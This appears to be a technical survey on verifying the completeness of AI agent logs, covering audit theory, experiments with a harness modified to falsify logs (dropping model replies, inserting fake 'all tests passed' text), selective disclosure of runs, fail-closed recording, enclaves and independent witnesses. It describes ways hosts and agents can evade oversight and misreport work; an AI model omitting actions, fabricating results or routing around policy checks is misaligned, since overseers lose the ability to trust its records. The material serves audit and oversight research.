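
In the model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may omit actions from them, but never invents actions. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the resulting records. The decision rule uses only the records and must be sound, meaning it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

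Let $R(w)$ be the records in world $w$, and let $V$ be the rule that turns records into a verdict. Suppose the claim is true in $w_1$ and false in $w_2$, but both worlds have the same records. The rule cannot tell them apart, so

$$R(w_1)=R(w_2)\;\Rightarrow\; V(R(w_1))=V(R(w_2))$$

The paper's lemma is that the verdict in both worlds must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$.

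If the only records are the audited party's and they show only approved emails, those may be all the emails sent, or the agent may also have sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log. Since such an omission is possible for any log, a sound rule can never return "supported" from the audited party's records alone. A further corollary extends this to signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by an independent party, because an email that never entered the log changes none of them.

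The same reasoning applies to a host that claims to have published every run. Whatever list of runs its records contain, the host could have performed another run and left it out.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof takes only a few lines, so its strength depends on its assumptions. One of them, that the audited party never invents entries, favors the host. Dropping it would allow more possible worlds, which cannot make a claim easier to support but could undermine a contradiction that relies on the host's own entries.

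Soundness is a strict standard because it allows no errors. Real auditors accept some risk of error, and a signed log from a host with little reason to lie is still evidence that nothing was left out. The lemma shows that the log cannot rule out an omission, but not how likely an omission is.

The corollaries also require that an extra violation could have happened without changing any independent record. If an agent can send email only through a gateway that records every message, it cannot send an extra email without changing that record. A log written by a program inside a TEE might also count as independent, even on the host's own machine, if the agent can act only through that program.

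A writer's independence is harder to establish than it appears in the model. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a mail gateway run by another team at the same firm. That may satisfy the firm's own auditors, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm would treat the gateway's log as another record written by the host.

### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

Zhao and colleagues apply the verdicts to an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval must go through an authorisation server and name the recipient and the exact file. The claim is that every such email in March complied.

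In one part of the case, the agent's signed, hash-chained log lists three emails and passes verification. But the mail gateway shows that four emails with attachments left the agent's account. An auditor with only the agent's log would have had no reason to look for a fourth.

Even so, the fourth email does not prove a violation. The server holds no approval for it, but the policy claim covers only emails that the agent sent. The agent may have sent this one by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor cannot decide whether the email broke the policy until another record shows who sent it. If the gateway had recorded which program submitted each message, the auditor might have been able to tell.

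A different email does contradict the claim. On 6 March, the agent sent an attachment to an outside address after a user confirmed it in the chat window. Under the policy, confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count as approval. The agent's log and the gateway both show the message, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no approval. The auditor can reject the claim about March based on this email alone, even if other records are missing.

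To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March to an approval and show that no email could have left by another route.

Refuting a claim is easier, but it can also require a complete record. The violation on 6 March is a missing approval, and the auditor can be sure it is missing only because the server's log contains every approval from that period. For another email in the case, the server had lost its log for the relevant hour during a storage migration, so the verdict was undecidable. A host could exploit this by deliberately losing a record that would have proved a violation. Zhao and colleagues recommend that auditors report a lost log as a separate failure, but leave open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

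### An experiment with falsified logs

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hash chain with a second log kept by somebody else. An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the code that passes messages between the model and its tools. The researchers modified a coding harness called aider so that it falsified its own log during programming tasks. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which said every test had passed.

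The hash chain over aider's log verified in all 28 runs, as it had to, because it covers whatever the harness writes, true or false. The researchers also kept a log outside the harness. A proxy copied every message between the harness and the model, while other software recorded which programs started and which files changed. By looking for items that appeared in only one of the two logs, the researchers found all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications, with no false alarms in 28 honest runs of the same harness.

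That test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules in advance and ran three harnesses with a model from a different company. They then altered copies of the logs, and the comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations. It also found omissions in the unaltered logs. One harness, SWE-agent, had left out 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, across 19 of its 28 runs. In most of these cases, it had rejected the model's reply, for example because the reply contained several calls at once, and had logged neither the reply nor the rejection.

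Without a second log for comparison, two AI models could not reliably tell whether an aider log was missing a reply. Dai and colleagues asked them whether each log was a faithful account. One model rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. The other rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 11 of 14 honest logs.

The main limitation for selective disclosure is that the experiment tested a dishonest harness but assumed an honest operator, the party that runs the machines and keeps the second log. An agent's host may control both, and could then rewrite the second log or run the agent somewhere else. To check for rewriting, the researchers obtained the model company's stored copies of all 708 calls from the harder test, and every copy matched. This check would expose a host that altered the log of a known call, but not one that made extra runs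 through another account. The experiments also covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, and the test with 28 falsified logs used only one harness.

### Estimating how much is missing

When several logs are incomplete, an auditor may be able to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Theodoro uses capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. If one log contains $n_1$ actions, another contains $n_2$, and $m$ actions appear in both, the simplest estimate of the total is

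$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For example, if one log has 80 actions, another has 75, and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 100. Together the logs contain 95 different actions, so about five are missing from both.

Theodoro tested a version of this method on a system whose logging components he repeatedly shut down and restarted. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. He excluded another 23 runs for integrity problems, and counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. The method relied heavily on a record of the system's final state, which showed what the actions had changed. Without that record, using only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs.

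The estimate can also fail without warning when the losses are related to the actions themselves. In one simulation, Theodoro made losses a fifth more common among actions that the final-state record could not show. The interval then contained the true total only 18.7% of the time, but it was barely wider than before. The relation is much stronger when a host deliberately keeps a run out of every log, so the method is better suited to accidental losses.

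### Are signed logs enough?

Zhao and colleagues argue from their corollary that signed logs are not enough, because a signature authenticates the entries but cannot reveal events that were never logged. They advise buyers who are offered "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write. A legal duty to keep logs is not sufficient either. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

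Signed logs are still useful because they limit what a host can do later. If a trading agent's host logs a decision on Monday and an outsider holds a checkpoint that covers it, the host cannot remove the decision undetected on Friday after the price has fallen. The log also commits the host to an account of events, which an omitted output can contradict if it turns up later.

This protects investors against a host that picks among logged decisions after the outcome is known, but not against one that selects decisions before logging them. A host with twenty trading accounts can also keep a separate log for each, with regular checkpoints from the first day, and show investors only the log of the most profitable account. That log could mislead them even if it contains every trade in the account.

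## What would a completeness guarantee have to cover?

A claim that a record is complete means little until the host specifies what the record covers. For example, a trading agent's log can contain every trade in one account and still mislead investors about nineteen other accounts. Under a precise completeness guarantee, for every event in the declared scope, either the record contains the event or the verifier can tell that something is missing, except with a stated small probability.

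If $E_S$ is the set of events that happened within the declared scope $S$, and $R$ is the set of events in the record, then whatever the host does,

$$\Pr[\,E_S\not\subseteq R\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Check}(R)=1\,]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\mathrm{Check}(R)=1$ means that the verifier accepts the record as complete. The soundness of an output proof limits the chance that a verifier accepts something the agent did not produce. Record completeness limits the chance that a verifier accepts a record with something missing.

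A completeness guarantee has to let the verifier detect missing events. It cannot ensure that every event reaches the record, because no cryptography can stop the owner of a machine from switching it off. If a crash destroys ten runs and the verifier can see the gap, the guarantee still holds, but the verifier does not treat the record as complete. The host may also redact an entry, as long as the verifier can see that the event took place.

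The probability $\varepsilon$ is tiny if the check relies only on cryptography, but not if the verifier checks only a sample of runs. Suppose a model company gives the verifier a list of the host's 100 runs, and the verifier checks whether ten of them, chosen at random, appear in the host's record. If the host left out one run, the verifier will miss the omission 90% of the time. If it left out twenty, the verifier will miss all of them about 10% of the time. A figure for $\varepsilon$ therefore has to come with the number of omissions it applies to.

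### Occurrence and completeness in financial audits

Financial auditors already treat genuineness and completeness as separate claims. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains the distinction in a guide to the international auditing standard ISA 315. Occurrence means that the transactions in a company's books really happened, and completeness means that the books contain every transaction they should.

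Auditors test the two claims in opposite directions. To test the occurrence of sales, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and looks for the matching invoices and customer orders. To test completeness, the auditor starts with customer orders and looks for them in the ledger. For unpaid bills, auditors compare the company's list with statements from its suppliers.

An output proof lets a verifier confirm that the agent made a published decision. To check that the host's record is complete, the verifier needs a source outside it, such as the exchange's list of trades or the model company's bills. The host has a reason to leave out losing runs, and a discarded run may leave no trace with anyone except the model company.

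Zhao and colleagues apply the distinction to claims about agents but leave out materiality, the auditors' practice of tolerating errors too small to matter. That practice would be risky here. In the earlier example of twenty passes on a safety check, one extra run that the host could omit cut the odds in favour of "safe" by a factor of more than seven.

### Comparison with host-independent autonomy

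Host-independent autonomy, a goal Grigor and colleagues have not yet reached, concerns the agent's decisions, while record completeness concerns what other people learn about them. Either can hold without the other. For example, a host might start its trading agent only when the latest prices favour buying. The record could contain every run even though the host had covertly steered the agent by choosing when to run it.

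If a host runs twenty accounts and shows only the luckiest, all twenty agents could still meet the literal definition of autonomous.

### Scope and channels

A record can be complete only for defined events and monitored channels. For example, a record of every order that VeriTrade sends to the exchange CoW Swap would omit its trades on any other exchange.

The events that a completeness guarantee must cover are hard to define. In one of his simulations, Theodoro gave an office agent a tool that runs a script of many operations in a single call. The agent performed 86% of its 1,283 actions through that tool, and the logs had one entry per script. Those logs were complete if an event is a tool call, but if an event is a change to a customer's data, most events had no entry of their own.

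The gap was also hard to recognise. With the tool, Theodoro's 95% interval for the true number of actions contained that number only 76% of the time, compared with 95% without it. His method reported missing actions in nearly every trial with the tool and in every trial without it, so the warning was no help in detecting that a whole channel was invisible. A log can also contain entries that don't correspond to any action. *No Decision Without a Record* describes a log of permission decisions that included 287 decisions on requests that never received an answer.

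Hosts can make a claim easier to prove by narrowing its scope. In the hypothetical case by Zhao and colleagues, the firm tells the public that "a person approves every external email". The claim an auditor can check covers only emails with attachments, sent in one month under one version of the policy, and it lets a person approve several documents at once. This narrower claim is honest if the firm publishes its terms, but a reader who sees only the slogan will assume that the checked claim covers much more.

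The table sets out five scopes for the trading agent, each of which includes the ones above it.

| Declared scope | What the record has to contain | Selection that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of a run | All model replies, tool calls and retries behind a published decision | Withholding whole runs |
| Every run of one instance | All runs by one copy of the agent, trading through one account | Running many copies and showing one |
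| Every instance of one configuration | All accounts traded by that exact agent | Trying many versions and showing one |
| Every configuration tried | All accounts traded by any version | Choosing the dates |
| Every period | All of these from the first run onwards, including closed accounts | Choosing the inputs or the measure of success |

### Every step of a run

A trace can include an agent's main actions and still leave out the steps that explain them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The trace includes both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version on the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around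 it.

According to Nian and colleagues, current tools rarely record retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents as distinct phases of a run. They propose two measures of the problem. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases that the record shows:

$$\mathrm{LPC}=\frac{\text{phases visible in the record}}{\text{phases that took place}}$$

Gap burden is the total length of the phases that are not visible. A record with 90% coverage could be missing a phase of one step or a thousand steps, and only the gap burden distinguishes the two.

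Both measures depend on phases that the record may not show, so researchers can calculate them in an experiment where they know what happened, but an auditor with only the record cannot. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that if a record contains no approval phase, either nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. They suggest that the software mark the start and end of each phase, but leave this as an open problem.

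Recording blocked attempts need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers that intercepts tool calls before they run and records whether it allowed, blocked or held each one. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. In a small test, it blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Aegis can intercept only the calls that pass through it, and its records do not cover a full chain of agents delegating work to one another.

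Reconstructing missing steps afterwards is much less promising. Another method by members of the team hides statistical patterns in each agent's words so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part of a text. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly, but it works only on surviving text, so it cannot recover a draft that the host deleted.

A complete record of a run's steps would show investors the doubts that the trading agent listed before it recommended a purchase. It would also show if a coding agent had tried 300 statistical tests in one run and reported only the best result. But the host could still discard the whole run and publish a different one with an equally complete record.

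### Every run of one instance

An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own memory and, in this example, its own trading account. A complete record of an instance has to include runs that crashed, runs the host stopped and runs whose results nobody used. If the host ran the agent ten times before the agent recommended buying, the record would show investors all ten runs.

A complete record of each instance helps less when new instances are easy to start. If the host can start a fresh copy for every attempt, each copy's complete record may contain only one run, and the host can show only the copy that gave the answer it wanted. A three-month trading record is harder to produce this way because each attempt takes three months, but the host can still run twenty accounts at once and show only the best one.

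### Every instance of one configuration

Suppose that 1,024 copies of an agent each predict, once a day for ten days, whether a price will rise or fall. Their predictions are no better than coin flips. The probability that a particular copy is right all ten times is

$$\left(\frac12\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024}$$

so the expected number of perfect records is $1024\times\frac{1}{1024}=1$. If the copies guess independently, the chance of at least one perfect record is

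$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1024}\right)^{1024}\approx 63\%$$

The host would need about 3,070 copies for a 95% chance that at least one gets all ten predictions right. If it can steer the copies by wording their inputs differently, it needs only 1,024, one for each possible sequence of ten predictions, and one copy is then certain to be right every time. At VeriTrade's speed, a host could collect 1,024 proved predictions in about 99 minutes a day.

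The winning copy's log would pass every test of its own completeness. It would contain ten predictions, each with a valid proof and an outside checkpoint from before the price moved. An investor who saw the other 1,023 logs would recognise that the winning copy had been lucky, because about ten copies would have nine correct predictions, about 252 would have exactly five, and the average would be close to five.

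Investment companies have used the same strategy with mutual funds. In fund incubation, a company starts several funds privately, waits to see how they perform and opens some of them to the public. In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) found that funds in incubation outperformed other funds by 3.5% after adjustment for risk. They also attracted more money when they opened, but their performance advantage then disappeared.

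*Watch out for fairy tale returns*, a Darden School of Business article about the research, adds that companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds between 1996 and 2005. The practice inflated average risk-adjusted returns by 0.84% when every fund counted equally. One company started about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but it performed only moderately well as a public fund.

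Luck explains only part of the 3.5%. According to *Star Creation*, some companies subsidised their private funds and stopped after opening them. The Darden article notes that managers of private funds can also take bigger risks and do not have to handle investors moving money in and out. An agent's host could create similar differences, for example by giving its test accounts cheaper trades than customers will get.

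Fund companies also do not always release their best performer. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that incubated funds outperformed others by up to 3.41% a year on average, but that many released funds had done worse than others during incubation. These underperformers tended to be of types that attract a lot of money. A verifier who learns that a host ran twenty copies therefore cannot assume that the host published the best performer and correct for that.

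Evans also found that excluding small funds did not remove the bias from fund data, but filtering by a fund's age or by the date it received its public ticker symbol did. A verifier could similarly ignore results from before a host publicly registered an instance. The host might then register 1,024 instances, so the verifier would also need to see the ones the host later abandoned.

### Every configuration tried

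In the framework by Grigor and colleagues, a host that replaces one data source creates a new agent with no history. So a host can try fifty versions, choose the most profitable and publish a complete record of every account that version traded. Meta had a similar choice among its 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena.

To rule out selective disclosure, the record has to include the versions of the agent that the host rejected. Deciding what counts as a try is difficult, because engineers run unfinished agents all day to find faults, and a list of every such run would be long and mostly irrelevant. Choosing between versions can also be a legitimate part of development.

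A more practical scope for the trading agent might be every version that placed an order with real money, plus every version whose simulated results influenced the choice. The simulated versions are hard to check, because a host can run simulations on machines that nobody else knows about. The scope also has to name the organisations involved, or the host could avoid disclosing failed versions by having a subsidiary run them.

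### Every period

Even a record of all versions and accounts can mislead if the host chooses the dates after seeing the results. Suppose an agent's monthly returns are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The best of twelve months will, on average, be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The host could publish a complete record of that month alone and omit nothing from its declared scope.

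Starting the record with the first run prevents this only if the record also keeps agents that no longer exist. A list of "all our agents" in December may omit those that lost money and were shut down in June. Finance researchers call the resulting error survivorship bias. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, reports several estimates of its size. One study found that including only funds that survived for ten years raised the measured average return by 1.4% a year. Another put the bias at 0.8% a year, and a third found between zero and 2%.

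A bias of 1.4% a year compounds to about 15% over ten years. The bias could be larger for agents, since a host can start and shut down an agent much faster than a company can open and close a mutual fund.

### Rules, shared records, freshness and endings

Even with a record of every run in every period, the host can still choose a flattering measure. It could record 1,024 accounts and advertise the average return of those that "completed the programme", a group it defined after seeing the results. The host therefore has to fix its reporting rule, including the measure and how it treats failed runs, before it knows any results.

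The result of Theodoro's main experiment depended on how he treated runs with integrity problems. His method met its target when he excluded them, but the verdict became "not shown" when he counted them as failures. He had registered the criterion in advance and published both results, so readers know which one he had planned. A host without a fixed rule could have chosen the result it preferred.

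Professional auditors have a similar rule. Zhao and colleagues cite ISAE 3000, an international standard that requires auditors to ask, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

The host also has to fix the inputs in advance, because it usually decides what the agent sees. If the host asks for advice only about cryptocurrencies that are already rising, the agent will look better than it is even if the record includes every run. A fixed schedule, such as one run at noon every day with the latest prices for ten named currencies, removes that choice.

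Everyone must also see the same record. Otherwise, a host with twenty accounts could give each of twenty investors a list containing a different account and call every list complete.

The guarantee must also cover freshness. A record that was complete in March will still pass its checks in June, even though it lacks three months of losses. The verifier can choose a random number and ask the host to include it in a new signed statement of the record's latest root. Individual entries also need limits on when they could have been made. A randomness beacon can show that an entry was made no earlier than a certain time, and an outside party's timestamp can show that it was made no later than another.

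A record needs an end marker so a verifier can tell when the newest entries are missing. In one test in *No Decision Without a Record*, the database confirmed entries before saving them permanently. Crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, but every remaining chain still passed verification.

For a single run, the end marker can be a closing entry that gives the number of steps and the reason the run stopped. If the record has a start entry but no closing entry, the verifier knows that either the run or the record was cut off. An agent that operates indefinitely can close each day with an entry that gives the number of runs, even if it is zero, so that the verifier can notice a missing day. These entries do not reveal a run for which the host wrote neither a start entry nor a closing entry.

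### Proving that an entry is absent

Cryptography can prove that a committed set does not contain a particular item. Suppose a host's record contains four runs with the identifiers 120, 270, 410 and 660. The host sorts them, builds a Merkle tree and publishes the root:

$$H\big(H(h_{120}\,\|\,h_{270})\,\|\,H(h_{410}\,\|\,h_{660})\big)$$

where $h_{120}$ is the hash of entry 120, and so on. An investor asks about run 350. The host reveals entries 270 and 410, together with the hashes $h_{120}$ and $h_{660}$. The investor recomputes the root and confirms that 270 and 410 occupy the second and third positions. In a sorted list, nothing can lie between neighbours, so the set does not contain run 350.

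The same method can prove that an answer to a question is complete. If the investor asks for all runs numbered from 200 to 500, the host has to show 270 and 410, plus the neighbours on either side, 120 and 660. Leaving out 270 would expose a gap in the positions. This stops a host from committing to a full set of runs and then leaving some out of its answer.

The proof works only if the list is sorted. If the host had secretly committed to the order 120, 270, 410, 350, the entries 270 and 410 would still be neighbours, and the investor would wrongly conclude that run 350 was not in the set. So somebody has to check the order of the whole list, or the host has to prove that it is sorted. To prove that run 900 is absent, the host also has to show that 660 is the last entry.

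The internet's domain name system uses the same idea on a large scale. *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) describes how a server can prove that a domain name does not exist. Vcelak, in a proposal for a newer method, explains that the operator signs a record for each pair of consecutive names in sorted order, and the server answers with the record for the two names on either side of the missing one. According to an early draft by Gieben, a single signed "no such name" message would be unsafe because an attacker could replay it when someone asks about a name that does exist.

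An example from CircleID (2021), a website about internet infrastructure, uses hashes in place of names. The server's response to a query for example.name showed that no name had a hash between 5SU9… and 5T48…. The hash of example.name begins with 5SVV, which falls in that range, so the name does not exist. Hashing the names protects privacy, since each response in the older system reveals two other names. A host that proves a run absent would likewise reveal two other runs' identifiers unless it hashed them.

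These proofs settle the question for domain names because the operator's list determines which names exist, whereas a host's list does not determine which runs took place. If the host made five runs and left run 350 out of the set before publishing the root, it could still correctly prove that the set did not contain run 350. An investor could treat that proof as evidence of an omission only if they received the output of run 350 some other way, with a valid proof that included its identifier.

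## How can every run be forced into the record?

A host's list would show which runs took place if no output could leave the agent without an entry on the list. Engineers can try to ensure this by making the agent's software write a record before it acts, putting outside witnesses on the agent's channels, comparing the host's log with records that other organisations keep anyway, or giving the agent sole control of the account it publishes through. Each method covers only what passes through a particular point, so its value depends on who controls that point and what can bypass it.

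### Recording before acting

Many systems let an agent act first and save the log entry afterwards, so a crash in between leaves an action with no record. *No Decision Without a Record* cites a company's gateway to language models whose first audit queue worked this way and silently lost data while in use. A fail-closed design writes the record first and blocks the action if the write fails.

The study tested one such design, Oathpost, which checks an agent's tool calls against an organisation's rules:

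1. The agent's client software holds back a tool call and asks a decision service whether the call may run.
2. The service evaluates the rules and looks up related facts, such as spending limits and whether an operator has blocked the tool.
3. It adds its decision to a hash chain in a database and waits until the database has saved the entry to disk.
4. It then tells the client whether to run the call.
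5. If any of this fails, the service returns an error instead of a decision, and the client refuses the call.

The refusal in the last step is optional and off by default in Oathpost. With refusal off, a client that gets no answer runs the call and notes in a local journal that it did so without a decision. The study recommends turning refusal on wherever the rules are meant to block anything.

It defines a complete record by five properties:

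- If a client received a decision, the chain contains exactly one record of it, with the same outcome.
- No request has more than one decision record.
- Every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent.
- The chain's numbering and hashes are intact.
- A client set to fail closed runs a call only after it receives a recorded permission. A client set to fail open leaves either a decision record or a note in its journal for every call it runs.

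To test them, the researcher sent the service about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds and caused a fault from the 20th second to the 40th. The 13 kinds of fault included killing or freezing the database, cutting its network connection, filling its disk and killing the decision service itself. The experiment had five runs for each fault and five with no fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. A separate program kept its own list of requests and answers and compared it with the chain after each run.

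Each of the 125,112 decisions that clients received appeared exactly once in the chains. Every record had a corresponding request, and all 70 chains passed verification. The service refused another 29,166 requests and left 1,668 unanswered. In 20 more runs, the researcher sent 17,810 calls through the client software while killing the database, the decision service or a cache, and no fail-closed call ran without a recorded permission.

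With the safe setting, five crashes erased no decisions. The test mentioned earlier, in which crashes erased seven decisions, ruled out the possibility that the checker could not detect losses. In that test, the database confirmed entries before saving them, and the checker found a loss in each of five runs.

The absence of losses across 125,112 decisions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because entries are at risk mainly in the fraction of a second around a failure, and most types of fault occurred only five times. The tests also ran on one laptop, and the same person built the system and the checker.

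The chain also contained decisions that never took effect. It had records for the 287 unanswered requests mentioned earlier and for one refused request. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6%, arrived after the client's two-second limit, when a fail-closed client would already have refused the call. An auditor therefore cannot read the chain as a list of actions. A host could falsely claim that an embarrassing decision in the log was never carried out, and the auditor would need another record, such as the exchange's, to check.

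One customer's hash chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions. The rate is limited because the service must add entries to a chain one at a time. Each entry takes about 13 milliseconds, of which saving to disk accounts for only about 2.5. Separate chains can run in parallel, and four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. The rate fell to about one decision a second when the researcher simulated a distant database by adding 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction.

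These limits matter little for slow agents. One chain handling 58.5 decisions a second could serve more than 300 copies of the trading agent VeriTrade if each requested permission once every 5.8 seconds.

The bigger limitation is that the study assumes that the operator is honest and that every call goes through the service. A dishonest host could change the client so that it never contacts the service. The host could also delete the newest entries before a checkpoint covered them, and in the tests up to several hundred entries at a time had no checkpoint. Even with an unmodified client, the service records only decisions about tool calls. If VeriTrade recommends selling and the host discards the recommendation before the agent places an order, there is no call to record.

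### Enclaves that wait for a public ledger

In *Giving State to the Stateless*, Kaptchuk, Green and Miers (2019) put the check inside a TEE's enclave, where the host cannot control it. The enclave runs a program's next step only after it receives proof that a public ledger has accepted an entry. The ledger is an append-only list that issues a proof of publication for every post. The enclave needs no lasting memory beyond one secret key, and it has to communicate through a host that may be malicious.

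For each step of the program:

1. The host commits to the next input and posts the commitment on the ledger, together with any public message from the previous step.
2. The ledger returns a proof of publication.
3. The host gives the enclave the input, the proof and the encrypted state that the enclave produced last time.
4. The enclave checks that the proof is valid, that the commitment matches the input and that the state belongs at this point in the chain of posts.
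5. It runs the step, then returns the output, a new encrypted state and any message that the host has to post before continuing.

The host could still save an old encrypted state and run the same step again in the hope of a better result. To prevent this, the enclave computes the program's random numbers $\bar r_i$ from its secret key $K$ and the ledger post:

$$(k_{i+1},\,\bar r_i)=\mathrm{PRF}_K(\text{hash of post } i)$$

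where $\mathrm{PRF}$ is a function whose results look random to anyone without the key, and $k_{i+1}$ is the key that encrypts the next state. The hash depends on the input and on every earlier post in the chain, so repeating a step gives exactly the same output. A host that wants a different output has to make a new post, which everyone can see.

One application that Kaptchuk and colleagues describe is a log of who opens confidential files. The enclave holds the key to the files. When a user asks for a file, the enclave encrypts the file's name so that only an auditor can read it, and decrypts the file only after the user has posted the encrypted name on the ledger. The auditor gets a full list of the files the enclave opened, and the public learns nothing about the files.

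A trading agent could use the same two steps. The enclave would first produce the recommendation in a form that only an auditor can read, and would show the host the readable version only after the host had posted the unreadable one. The host would have to decide whether to publish a recommendation before knowing what it was, which removes most of the benefit of choosing which ones to publish.

The enclave cannot force the host to post anything, as Kaptchuk and colleagues acknowledge. A host can abandon a run at any point, but the posts it has already made stay on the ledger, so a verifier can see that a run began and ask what happened to it. The host can also start the same program again under a new identifier. The enclave can prevent this by computing the identifier from its own key and the program, so that each program can start only once on that enclave, but it cannot stop the host from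 starting the program on another machine.

There is a bigger gap if the model runs outside the enclave, as it does for VeriTrade. The model's reply is then an input to the enclave's program, and the host sees each input before committing to it, so the host could ask the model ten times and commit to the reply it likes best. Closing this gap requires running the model inside the enclave or having the enclave call the model company over a connection that the host cannot read.

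Waiting for the ledger can also take too long. On Bitcoin, a post takes about 70 minutes on average to receive the confirmations that the prototype required, while the enclave's checks took about ten milliseconds. VeriTrade would be trading on prices more than an hour old. Kaptchuk and colleagues suggest faster blockchains or an ordinary server that signs each post, but a dishonest server could sign two conflicting chains. Bitcoin deters forgery by making it expensive. The researchers estimated that forging a proof of seven blocks would cost an attacker at least 87.5 bitcoins in lost mining rewards, although the attacker could spread that cost over many enclaves. If someone extracted an enclave's key, the protocol would fail completely.

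### Witnesses on every channel

Oathpost records only tool calls, which leaves out everything the model writes before it tries to act. The independent recorders in *HANSARD*, which it calls witnesses, take no instructions from the agent and cover five capture points:

- calls to a model
- calls to tools
- messages between agents
- writes to an agent's memory
- delegation of a task to another agent

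If the host of a trading agent discarded a recommendation after reading it, the witness on the model channel would already have recorded the call.

Before the system starts, its deployer publishes a signed list of the channels that have witnesses and the known channels that have none. Each witness keeps its signing key in a TEE, links its numbered events in a hash chain and continuously publishes Merkle roots to a transparency log. If event 58 arrives straight after event 56, an alarm goes off. But if the host removes event 57 and no later event arrives, nobody will notice unless the witness also has to write a closing entry.

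The published list is also useful in a later dispute. If a host has promised to record every model call but cannot produce those records, an investigator knows that evidence is missing. Without the list, the host could say it never kept such records.

*HANSARD* assumes that some of the people who run the witnesses may be dishonest. It asks the model company, the tool providers and the host each to run witnesses and publish roots, so that a dishonest operator's omissions conflict with somebody else's record. It concedes that no design can defeat dishonest operators if one organisation controls all the records. Under its rules for evidence, a record from a single witness can support only a description of what that witness recorded. To name the organisation responsible for some harm, an investigator also needs causal evidence, backed by witnesses in separate organisations.

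An action that bypasses the witnesses leaves no gap in the record, so *HANSARD* requires a list of unwatched channels before any claim of completeness. Testing can help to draw up that list. *No Decision Without a Record* describes a tool, guardscope, that compares the actions an operating system's core observed with those a control checked, and classes each one as checked, bypassed or prevented. Such a test finds routes that the system's builders overlooked, but a host could add a new route later.

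*HANSARD* proposes an architecture, but nobody has yet measured how well it works. The paper reports no experiment on how many omissions the witnesses would catch, and it leaves open whether running them would be practical in a busy system.

### Matching records that others already keep

Some independent records exist without anyone installing a witness. When an agent sends an email, places an order or calls a commercial model, another organisation usually keeps its own record. A verifier can compare these records with the host's log.

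| Record-keeper | Events it can confirm | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Every email that passed through it | Drafts, and emails sent by another route |
| Model company | Every model call from a known account | Calls from other accounts or to other models |
| Exchange | Every order or trade from a known account | Recommendations that never became orders |
| Notary for web proofs | Every session it helped to set up | Sessions run without a notary |

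As in a financial audit, the verifier has to check the host's log against the exchange's records and the exchange's records against the log. Suppose the log lists 412 orders and the exchange lists 415 trades from the same account, but only 410 events appear in both. Two orders in the log have no matching trade, perhaps because they expired or because the host invented them. Five trades are missing from the log, so either the log is incomplete or somebody else used the account. Comparing only the totals would show a difference of three, although seven events are unmatched.

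Matching is much easier if both records carry the same identifier for each event. The checker in *No Decision Without a Record* matched requests by identifier and ignored their timing, which mattered because some decisions arrived seconds late. Without identifiers, a verifier can also count one action twice. When the researcher killed the cache, 65 calls had both a decision record and a note that the call had run without a decision.

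The verifier has to trust the record-keeper and should get the record directly from it, since a host that forwards an exchange's list could remove lines. The earlier experiment with falsified logs shows how useful a model company's stored copies can be. But the company may refuse to show an outsider its customer's records, or may delete them after a few months, so it is best for the host to authorise access before any dispute arises.

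Different records can complement one another. If a host re-runs VeriTrade until it recommends buying, the exchange's records will show one trade, and only Anthropic's records of the host's account will show the other attempts.

### Giving the agent sole control of its account

A host that has the password to an agent's account can write posts, delete them or hold them back. In 2024, people from Nous Research and the TEE project Teleport tried to give up the password to their own agent's X account. The agent, TEE_HEE, ran in a TEE. It launched on 29 October, according to *truth of AI Agent*, a post by Phala, the company behind the software it ran on.

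The handover worked as follows:

1. The developers gave the enclave the login details of an email account and an X account.
2. The enclave checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password to one that only the enclave knew.
3. It changed the X password in the same way, linked X to that email account, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
4. It produced an attestation that included the name of the X account, so followers could check that this program had taken control.
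5. It then posted every 30 minutes.

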